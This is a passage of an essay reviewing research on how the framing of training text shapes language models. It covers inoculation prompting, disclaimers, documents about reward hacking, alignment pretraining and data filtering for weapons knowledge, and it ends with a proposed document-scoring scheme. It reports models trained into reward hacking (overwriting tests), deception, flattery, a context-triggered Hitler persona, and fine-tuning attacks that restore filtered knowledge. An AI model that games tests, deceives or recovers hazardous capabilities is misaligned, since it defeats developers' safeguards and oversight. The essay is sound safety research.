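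A smaller experiment by Tan and colleagues suggests that attitude may sometimes not matter at all. They told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, trained on those lists, named the owl as its favorite animal 25 percent of the time, up from 10 percent. Telling this copy during training to either love or hate owls prevented the increase, but telling it to love birds did not. The researchers call this work preliminary, and number lists are a very unusual kind of text.

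Inoculation can also leave the behavior in place but tie it to a context. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, then tested it with harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Under these instructions, the trained model gave misaligned answers that ordinary GPT-4.1 did not give.

In another test, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. The researchers inoculated the model with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In nine of ten runs, the model rarely or never called itself Hitler without an instruction. With the training instruction, it did so almost every time, compared with 31 percent for models trained without inoculation. It also called itself Hitler at substantial rates when told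 "Never adopt any unexpected characters." The model evidently connected the persona with the instruction's words more than with their meaning.

Training a model on its own answers reduced this problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, with an instruction in the prompt that asked for wrong answers. When the instruction reappeared at test time, 11.6 percent of answers to the standard questions were misaligned if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers, and 21.6 percent if another model had. Most web text resembles the second case because the model being trained didn't write it.

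### Documents that only discuss a behavior

The fine-tuning examples above show an assistant doing something wrong, but many web pages only discuss wrongdoing. Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied documents of this second kind in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the measure of success, for instance by altering a test instead of writing a program that passes it.

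The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two sets of documents. The "pro" set described a fictional world in which Claude reward hacks whenever it can, and the "anti" set described one in which it never does. Both sets used the relevant vocabulary about equally often, and neither included demonstrations. The researchers trained several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that invited cheating, such as writing a glowing review of a phone from its specifications.

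The table shows the main results for Haiku, a smaller Claude model, and for XL, a model from an internal series. The results on attempts to overwrite a programming test come from a later check, after brief training in how to format answers.

| Behavior | Model | No extra documents | Pro documents | Anti documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | XL | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward hacking | Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
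| Reasoning about how to maximize reward | XL | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reasoning about how to maximize reward | Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| Attempts to overwrite a test | Haiku | 0.02% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

In Haiku, the pro documents also increased deception and political flattery, meaning answers that match the user's stated politics. The anti documents reduced the flattery but did not affect deception. However, the pro documents did not increase reward hacking in one model of the series, and the anti documents did not reduce it in the smallest model.

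The anti documents reduced the cheating but made both models in the table reason more about reward. Hu and colleagues think this is because some of the documents argued that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward. A text can apparently discourage a behavior while making the ideas behind it more prominent in a model's reasoning.

Realistic later training removed the most harmful effects. After either supervised training on conversations or reinforcement learning for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, models never or almost never overwrote a test, and the extra deception was gone. The one exception was that deceptive reasoning remained slightly raised after one form of reinforcement learning, at 1.5 percent compared with 0.1 percent. Models trained on pro documents still cheated slightly more, though the difference was not always significant. Anti documents still reduced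 cheating after reinforcement learning but not after supervised training. A company would normally use both kinds of training in sequence, which would probably remove more of these effects.

This study doesn't isolate framing as well as the insecure code experiment does, because its two sets made opposite factual claims about Claude instead of presenting the same facts with praise in one and criticism in the other. An article that criticized Claude for habitually cheating would have belonged in the pro set. The model probably learned mainly from the claim about what Claude does, in which case the criticism might not have helped.

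### False claims with a disclaimer

Other researchers have kept a false claim in the text and added a statement that it is false. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents, usually 40,000 for each false fact. Some were plausible facts, such as a golfer's decision about which tour to join, and others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

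The researchers then added a disclaimer to the top of every document, saying that the document was made up to mislead language models. A longer version also summarized the story and identified the false parts. Both versions reduced belief in the absurd facts but had little or no effect on belief in the plausible ones. When the researchers asked models directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted and understood the disclaimer, but training on it did not make them apply it.

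One change that did work was to train the model on conversations instead of documents, with an instruction that contained the false story, labelled it false and told the model to pretend it was true. After the researchers removed the instruction, the model no longer presented the story as fact. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the model learned the claims as part of a role and kept them separate from its normal answers. The same instruction was less reliable at the top of a document.

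Mayne and colleagues (2026) named this failure "negation neglect". In their best-known example, models were trained on stories about the singer Ed Sheeran winning Olympic gold in the 100 meters. The models came to treat his victory as real, although each story had strongly worded statements before and after it that it was fictional. In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) repeated this kind of test with Qwen3-8B. The table shows how often the model identified the invented content as fictional after training.

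| Invented content | No disclaimer | Disclaimer before and after | Penman's method, no disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheeran's victory | 22% | 22% | 94% |
| "Dentist" story | 30% | 0% | 76% |
| "Novelists" set | 1% | 1% | 89% |
| "Mixed" set | 7% | 12% | 94% |

There is no sign that the disclaimers helped. Averaged over the four rows, the model flagged the content 9 percent of the time with disclaimers and 15 percent without them. Most of the difference comes from the "Dentist" story, where the figure without disclaimers is very uncertain, so it would be wrong to conclude that disclaimers backfire.

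Penman's method uses a small additional network that adjust each training update so that the model learns both the content and the fact that it is fictional. Penman trained the network on answers from a copy of the model that could see both the document and a note about its status. The method's success shows that the model can store a claim as fiction, although ordinary training on a labeled document usually doesn't make it do so.

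The failure extends to behavior. Penman reports that when Mayne and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of misbehavior marked as forbidden, it misbehaved nearly as often as a model trained on the same examples without the label. This is the most worrying result for anyone hoping to neutralize a harmful text by adding a sentence that condemns it.

More natural rebuttals may work better. In informal experiments described on the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan found that a bare statement that a document was false mostly failed to change what models believed. Naming a known fiction author, or having a credible expert reject the claim, took about as many words and significantly reduced belief. If this holds up, an ordinary fact-check should do better than the artificial disclaimers in these studies, because models have already been trained on many novels and expert rebuttals.

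Slocum and colleagues tested whether the credibility of a claim's source affects how strongly a model believes it. They rewrote their documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, and found no strong effect. They cite earlier research in which models did learn to favor reliable-looking sources, so the question is still open.

### Why a reason may work better than a warning

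The idea about surprise may explain why a request for vulnerable code limited what the model learned, while a "forbidden" label barely did. A helpful assistant would be expected to write vulnerable code when a teacher asks for it, so the model can predict the answer without becoming malicious. A label that forbids a behavior gives no reason to expect that behavior next. If anything, it makes the next lines harder to predict, so the model has to change more to predict them.

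Framing affects information differently because specific details can rarely be predicted from the frame. A reader who knows that a story is fiction still can't guess the name of Sheeran's coach or the cost of the training center. The model has to store those details to predict them, and it may not store the label with them. The same is true of a chemical quantity or a step in assembling a weapon. The rewritten sentences in Li and colleagues' artificial drug world failed in the same way.

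The explanation has gaps. Slocum and colleagues' longer disclaimer summarized the false story, which should have made the rest of each document easier to predict, yet it hardly helped with plausible facts. It is also unclear why an instruction with the opposite meaning should bring back the Hitler persona. Where the framing appears may matter too, because the reason in the educational data came in a user's request, which chat models have learned to treat as a source of instructions, and a web page has no equivalent.

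For a scorer, the practical difference is between text that explains why it includes harmful words and text that only objects to them. A court report that quotes a threat as evidence explains the quotation, while a recruitment pamphlet with "we do not support this" at the top only objects to its contents. None of the experiments compared these two kinds of text, so the distinction is only a reasonable guess about web text.

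### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Fine-tuning experiments train a model on a lot of similar text in a short period. Slocum and colleagues found that models usually adopted a false fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 5 million is one part in 3 million. Some subjects in a real corpus have many times that much text, but the pages are spread across the whole training run and contradict each other. A single badly framed page probably has no measurable effect.

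These experiments also use uniform framing, which is unrealistic. Every insecure answer in the educational set had a legitimate purpose, and every Sheeran story had a disclaimer. A web corpus has reports, jokes, denunciations and praise of the same massacre. This variety could make framing more useful to a model, which can compare how different kinds of writers treat one event. It could also let a few enthusiastic pages teach an attitude that the model then shows only in similar contexts.

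Dubiński and colleagues provide some evidence for the second possibility. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in different proportions. They then tested the models with and without an instruction to format answers as a Python string, which resembled the code examples.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, no instruction | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, no instruction | GPT-4.1, Python format |
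|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The ordinary conversations hid the misalignment from the standard test, but some remained even when only 5 percent of the examples were insecure code. Most dangerous subjects make up a far smaller share of a corpus, and this training came after pretraining, so the rates are a poor guide to what a developer should expect from web text. They are still a reason to test a model in the style of the worst pages as well as in ordinary conversation.

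Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, come closer to the real setting. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, and in some runs added synthetic documents amounting to about 1 percent of the data. These documents showed AI systems choosing either a responsible or a harmful action in a difficult situation, and included an explanation of why the systems avoided the alternative. The researchers then asked each base model to choose between two such actions.

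The model without extra documents chose the harmful action 45 percent of the time. Adding synthetic stories of harmful AI raised this to 51 percent, and adding stories of responsible AI lowered it to 9 percent. On questions about situations the stories did not cover, the rate was 40 percent both without extra documents and with the harmful stories, and 6 percent with the responsible ones. After identical later training and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with responsible stories chose the harmful action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model without extra documents. The model with harmful stories also chose it less often than the model without extra documents, so an effect seen in a base model can reverse after later training.

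This is good evidence that pretraining documents can shape a disposition and that the effect can last. But like the reward-hacking study, it varied what the AI systems did more than how the writer treated their behavior. It also used a lot of text. One percent of the corpus was about 5 billion tokens, with roughly 2,800 documents for each question covered. And the stories were about AI systems, the role in which the researchers tested the model, whereas most pages on drugs or massacres are about people.

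In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanatory documents can prepare a model for bad examples it meets later. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and the training that produces an assistant. The researchers invented a word for a special research mode and wrote documents in which AI systems misbehave only in that mode. In one document, a user reports jaw pain and a heavy left arm, and the assistant advises waiting a few days. A researcher's note then explains that the answer plays down a possible heart attack and that the assistant would normally send the user to emergency care.

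The researchers first trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of such documents, then on thousands of examples of risky advice, each with an instruction saying that the special mode was on. When tested without the instruction, the model gave risky advice 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a model trained with the same instruction but without the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17 and 41 percent. Since both models were trained with the instruction, its effect must have come from the documents.

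The result did not replicate reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Prompts similar to the training instruction also brought back some of the misbehavior, even when they did not contain the invented word, and ordinary inoculation prompting worked at least as well with far less effort. Explanations in pretraining-style text can evidently affect what a model learns later, but developers could not yet depend on them for safety.

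The safety pretraining results don't show whether framing alone changes what a model learns, because rewriting changed more than the framing. The inserted reflections, which worked much better than neutral summaries, are stronger evidence, but they added a voice that ordinary web pages don't have. A more direct test would pretrain two small models on web text mixed with a realistic share of reports about crimes and attacks. The reports would cover the same facts, but one model would see versions that report the acts and the other would see versions that praise them. Researchers would then test both models' factual knowledge and the attitudes they express. If the models answered the factual questions equally well and differed only in attitude, a developer would have good reason to score framing and operational detail separately.

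## When is a responsibly framed text still too dangerous to train on?

Criticism doesn't change the instructions in a text, so a model can learn the same steps from the exposé (document F) as from the weapon manual it condemns (document E). If criticism raises a document's score, a developer could delete E, keep F and wrongly believe that the steps were gone.

Few exposés print a whole recipe, but scientific papers more often combine responsible framing with dangerous detail. A virology paper has a neutral tone, cites its sources and has a legitimate purpose, so it would score well on any rubric that rewards responsible framing. But a few such papers contain the knowledge developers least want a model to have. Some developers therefore remove dangerous knowledge from training data regardless of framing.

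### Filters that ignore framing

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's attempt to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. The researchers used a classifier to score each document for harmfulness and dropped every document that scored above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered documents.

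To choose a classifier, the team compared six methods, from matching a list of names to giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a "constitution" of written rules about what counts as harmful. They had no labeled documents to test the methods on, so they had language models write some. The harmless documents were answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and the harmful ones were answers to questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 of 0.96, but running it on the whole corpus would have cost too much. The team instead chose a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labeled examples, that reached 0.94.

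The test documents were all answers to science questions, so these scores don't show how the classifier treats a history or an exposé. Chen and colleagues don't mention giving a document credit for having a critical purpose. They also tried adding Claude as a second filtering step, but the model trained on that data did slightly better on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, than a model trained with no filter. They suspect that harm is hard to define in a prompt, so better wording may not settle borderline documents.

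The main result is a 33 percent relative reduction in accuracy on WMDP. Accuracy itself fell by only 2.9 points, from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing would score about 25 percent, and the researchers counted only accuracy above that level:

relative reduction = (33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33 percent

The filter therefore removed about a third of the knowledge that the test could detect, but this doesn't mean it made the model a third less dangerous. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the reduction could be anywhere from 25 to 41 percent if the two scores are off in opposite directions. The unfiltered model also had little of this knowledge. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

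Chen and colleagues did not test whether someone could restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did in *Deep Ignorance*, using 6.9-billion-parameter models that they trained on 550 billion tokens. In the first stage of their filter, a program looks for 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from biology papers. In the second, a classifier decides whether to remove any document with two or more of them. For the first 500 billion tokens, though, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught, about 35 million or 8.4 percent of the total. Only one version of the filter used the classifier, and only for the last 50 billion tokens.

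Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP biology questions that models can't easily guess from 43 percent to about 34 percent, a relative reduction of roughly half by Anthropic's method of calculation. General knowledge hardly changed. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the kind of papers the filter had removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, whereas attackers could usually undo earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, within several hundred steps.

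That resistance is impressive compared with other methods, but breaking it costs little. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such attack takes about $50 of computing, provided the attacker has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model. They also removed viral proteins from the training data of models trained on protein sequences, and fine-tuning restored the lost ability for at most about $80, even in the largest model.

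Suitable data may be much harder to get than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and that genuinely dangerous material could be even harder to collect. Filtering therefore gives the most protection against people who have neither the data nor the expertise.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers supplied the abstract of a relevant paper with each question, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, later training that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text, reduced this ability. But no defense they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

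O'Brien and colleagues also attacked two of the SafeLM models from the safety pretraining study. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and much more vulnerable to prompts that opened with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. They suggest that filtering can keep a model from learning precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but doesn't prevent propensities such as toxicity or willingness to comply. If they are right, deletion is better suited to documents that contain operational detail than to documents that endorse harm.

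Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro had a smaller effect. The model's score on the company's hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, which doubled the share of tasks it failed. But *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, K3, had solved only 33.3 percent, so the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement.

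*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed security data from midtraining and reinforcement learning but kept general coding tasks. K3.1 Pro builds on K3, so it had presumably already learned from security material in K3's pretraining. The result is therefore weak evidence of what filtering from the start would achieve. Cyberattack skill may also be unusually hard to filter out because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming.

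Not every developer filters out dangerous knowledge. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and personal data from the pretraining corpus of Beam, an open-weight model, and mentions detectors for individual harms only as a future plan. Beam scored 61 percent on a test of laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, well above the human expert benchmark of 31 percent. Its score was the highest of the 13 open models compared, though four others were within a point. The test consists of written questions, so it doesn't show whether Beam could guide someone through the laboratory work.

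### What the filters also remove

O'Brien and colleagues print random examples of what their two-stage filter removed. The examples include an article about a college basketball tournament canceled because of COVID-19, a report on oil prices that mentions a new variant, and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying. A better classifier would keep these. The filter also removed a review of infections and Crohn's disease, a study of hepatitis B patients, and an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics. Those errors are harder to avoid because medicine and weapons research share much of their vocabulary and some of their facts.

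In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on data with medical content filtered out, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. On multiple-choice tests, the filtered models did about as well as guessing in medicine and were not noticeably worse in biology or other subjects. When asked common health questions, models trained with the more precise version of the filter were about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model. These models still answered the questions, so a model without the relevant knowledge may give bad advice instead of none.

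The more precise version removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. The developer can let the model read the flagged tokens without learning to predict them, or replace them with a placeholder. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens preserved more of the model's ability in biology than removing documents did. Removing tokens would suit the exposé, since the developer could remove the steps and keep the reporting. The placeholder looks safer for a weapon manual, because Rathi and Radford warn that a model might still learn something from flagged text it reads as context.

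Security knowledge poses a similar problem because defenders need to know how attacks work. According to Maier, Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Maier's summary describes a test of the ability to attack software but none of the ability to defend it, so how much the cuts hurt defenders is unknown.

Removal also achieves less when the information is easy to find. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that if a model can look up harmful information with a search tool, a person can usually do the same without the model. This argument is strong for common drugs and basic hacking techniques. It is weaker for weapons that require assembling obscure findings from many papers, because a capable model could do much of that work.

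### The harm-reduction leaflet

The leaflet for people who inject drugs (document B) is the hardest case for a filter that ignores framing, because the instructions themselves protect the reader.

Training a model on the leaflet is riskier than printing it, because the model may repeat parts of it to anyone, including someone looking for a way to die. The model could also give a dangerous fact without the warning that appears next to it in the leaflet, or repeat outdated advice.

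But people will still ask about drugs if the leaflet is deleted. They may get an answer based on forum posts, or a wrong guess like those of the models trained without medicine. A broad filter would probably affect the leaflet more than the forum posts, because the leaflet uses standard medical terms and the posts use slang.

Developers can also guard against misuse in later training, for example by teaching the model to give safer-use advice to someone who injects drugs and crisis support to someone who seems suicidal. These safeguards sometimes fail, but on these subjects a failure usually reveals information that health services already publish. With a weapon that could kill thousands, even one failure might be too many. I think this difference justifies keeping a leaflet on safer injecting while removing some equally responsible texts about weapons.

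Another option is to leave the leaflet out of training and let the assistant look up the current version. This would probably work, since the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use text supplied in the prompt, and it would keep the advice up to date. It wouldn't help people who run a downloaded model without a search tool.

### Separate scores with a severity limit

A developer could handle these cases with three scores and one limit. The scheme below is a proposal, and its numbers are only illustrative.

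- **Detail, 0 to 3.** A 0 means no method, and a 1 means a method in general terms. A text with some usable steps but an essential part missing gets a 2, and one that a reader could follow gets a 3.
- **Endorsement, 0 to 3.** The score rises from none, through an admiring tone and open approval, to a call for readers to act.
- **Context, 0 to 2.** A 0 means that the detail serves no legitimate purpose. A text with a legitimate purpose that would work without the detail gets a 1, and one whose purpose depends on the detail gets a 2.

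The developer subtracts the context score from the detail score and removes the detailed passage if the result is 2 or more. The developer skips the subtraction for material above the severity limit, which here means instructions for weapons that could kill many people at once, so context doesn't offset detail in those cases. The endorsement score doesn't affect this calculation, but an endorsement score of 2 or 3 leads to a separate treatment, such as an inserted reflection or a rewrite.

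| Document | Detail | Endorsement | Context | Severity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Article on the Opium Wars | 0 | 0 | Not needed | Below the limit | Keep |
| B. Harm-reduction leaflet | 3 | 0 | 2 | Below the limit | 3 − 2 = 1, keep |
| C. News report of a stabbing | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 | Below the limit | Keep |
| D. Post praising an attack | 0 | 2 or 3 | Not needed | No instructions to assess | Add a reflection or rewrite |
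| E. Neutral weapon manual | 3 | 0 | 0 | Depends on the weapon | 3, remove in either case |
| F. Exposé that reproduces the manual | 3 | 0 | 1 or 2 | Depends on the weapon | Above the limit, remove the steps; below it, the result is 2 (remove) or 1 (keep) |

Unlike a single scale, the scheme lets the developer rewrite the post and delete the manual. The leaflet and the manual have the same detail score but get different results, because only the leaflet's detail is necessary to protect readers.

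If the weapon is below the limit, people could still disagree about the exposé. Most reporting on a weapon manual would work without the steps, so they would get a context score of 1 and be removed. The journalist might reply that the steps prove that the manual works and that the authorities ignored a real danger. That would justify a 2, and the steps would stay. Developers who think such proof is useful to readers but not for training a model could cap the context score at 1 for any detail that serves only as evidence.

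The leaflet is contested for a different reason. Some of its passages carry more risk than others, and its average score doesn't show this. Advice on avoiding infection has little other use, while information about doses is easier to misuse. Scoring each passage separately would let a developer keep the advice and consider the dose information more carefully, though the developer would still have to decide what to do with it.

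Scientific papers are a hard case for the limit. A paper with usable details about a dangerous pathogen could score 3 for detail, and 2 for context because vaccine researchers need those details. The paper would stay in the training data if it was below the limit, but the developer would remove the detailed passages if it was above the limit. This makes the model less useful to legitimate researchers, which is a deliberate tradeoff.

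The limit also protects against scoring errors. The context score depends on judgments about framing, which people agree on less reliably than more concrete features. Above the limit, misjudging a dangerous passage's purpose can't keep it in the training data, but underestimating its detail still can, so developers should have specialists check the detail score most carefully for the most severe harms.

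### Educational pretexts

A manual's context score depends on the purpose its details actually serve, so a disclaimer such as "for educational purposes only" should not raise it.

Lists of exceptions are easy to exploit if they name only subjects or purposes. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a safety classifier, includes chemical-weapons history, reporting on war and terrorism, and analysis of malware for defensive research among its examples of harmless activities. These are sensible exceptions, but a page presented as malware analysis could contain a complete working attack. An exception for defensive research would also need to limit the detail allowed.

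O'Brien and colleagues used a better approach when they graded the answers of models under attack. Their grading prompt has separate questions for whether the model refused, how correct the answer was and how specific it was. They also instructed the grader not to let disclaimers and warnings affect the score, except in creative writing. A developer could adapt the questions on correctness and specificity to measure detail in training documents.

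The developer should also test whether an educational format skews the scores, by scoring a scientific paper alongside versions of it rewritten as a lecture and an exam. O'Brien and colleagues print prompts for both rewrites, and the lecture prompt requires the model to keep all technical terms and numbers. If the lecture still gets a much lower detail score than the paper, the scorer is responding to the format.

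Genuine teaching material, such as a university lecture on a dangerous pathogen, can still exceed the limit because the teacher's sincerity doesn't make the details harder to misuse. Removing a passage from the corpus is not a judgment on the teacher, who can keep using it with students.

### Who should set the limit

Developers currently make most of these decisions themselves, often by comparing their models with others. Maier reports that Moonshot does not want open models to advance the state of the art in cyberattacks, and that it justified releasing K3.1 Pro partly because the model remained behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. Reflection AI similarly rates a model's risk as "Limited" if it causes no material shift compared with similar open models.

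Comparing a new model with existing ones is a reasonable way to estimate how much its release adds to the danger, but a poor way to set a limit, because each new model raises the level that the next developer can treat as normal. Every company could follow its rule honestly while attackers became more capable, without anyone having decided that the new level was acceptable.

A fixed limit based on consequences avoids this problem. Specialists in biosecurity, chemistry and computer security could define the most severe categories before a developer scores any documents. They should probably publish the categories but keep the detailed criteria private, because a precise list of forbidden facts could help an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues likewise withheld the documents their filter removed.

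The limit doesn't have to be the same for every user. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with small removable modules for subjects such as virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Text on each subject always updates that subject's module and only sometimes updates the rest of the model. With a module switched off, the model performs much like one trained without that subject. A company could give a vaccine laboratory access to the virology module and keep it switched off for everyone else. This works only while the company controls the weights. If it publishes them, it has to leave out any module it wouldn't give to everyone.

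Outside experts, and probably governments, have the strongest claim to set the limit for text about weapons that could kill many people, because most of the victims would never have chosen to use the model. Most of the leaflet's risks and benefits fall on people who use drugs, so they and the health workers who treat them should have much more say in setting the limit there than a biosecurity committee or an AI company.
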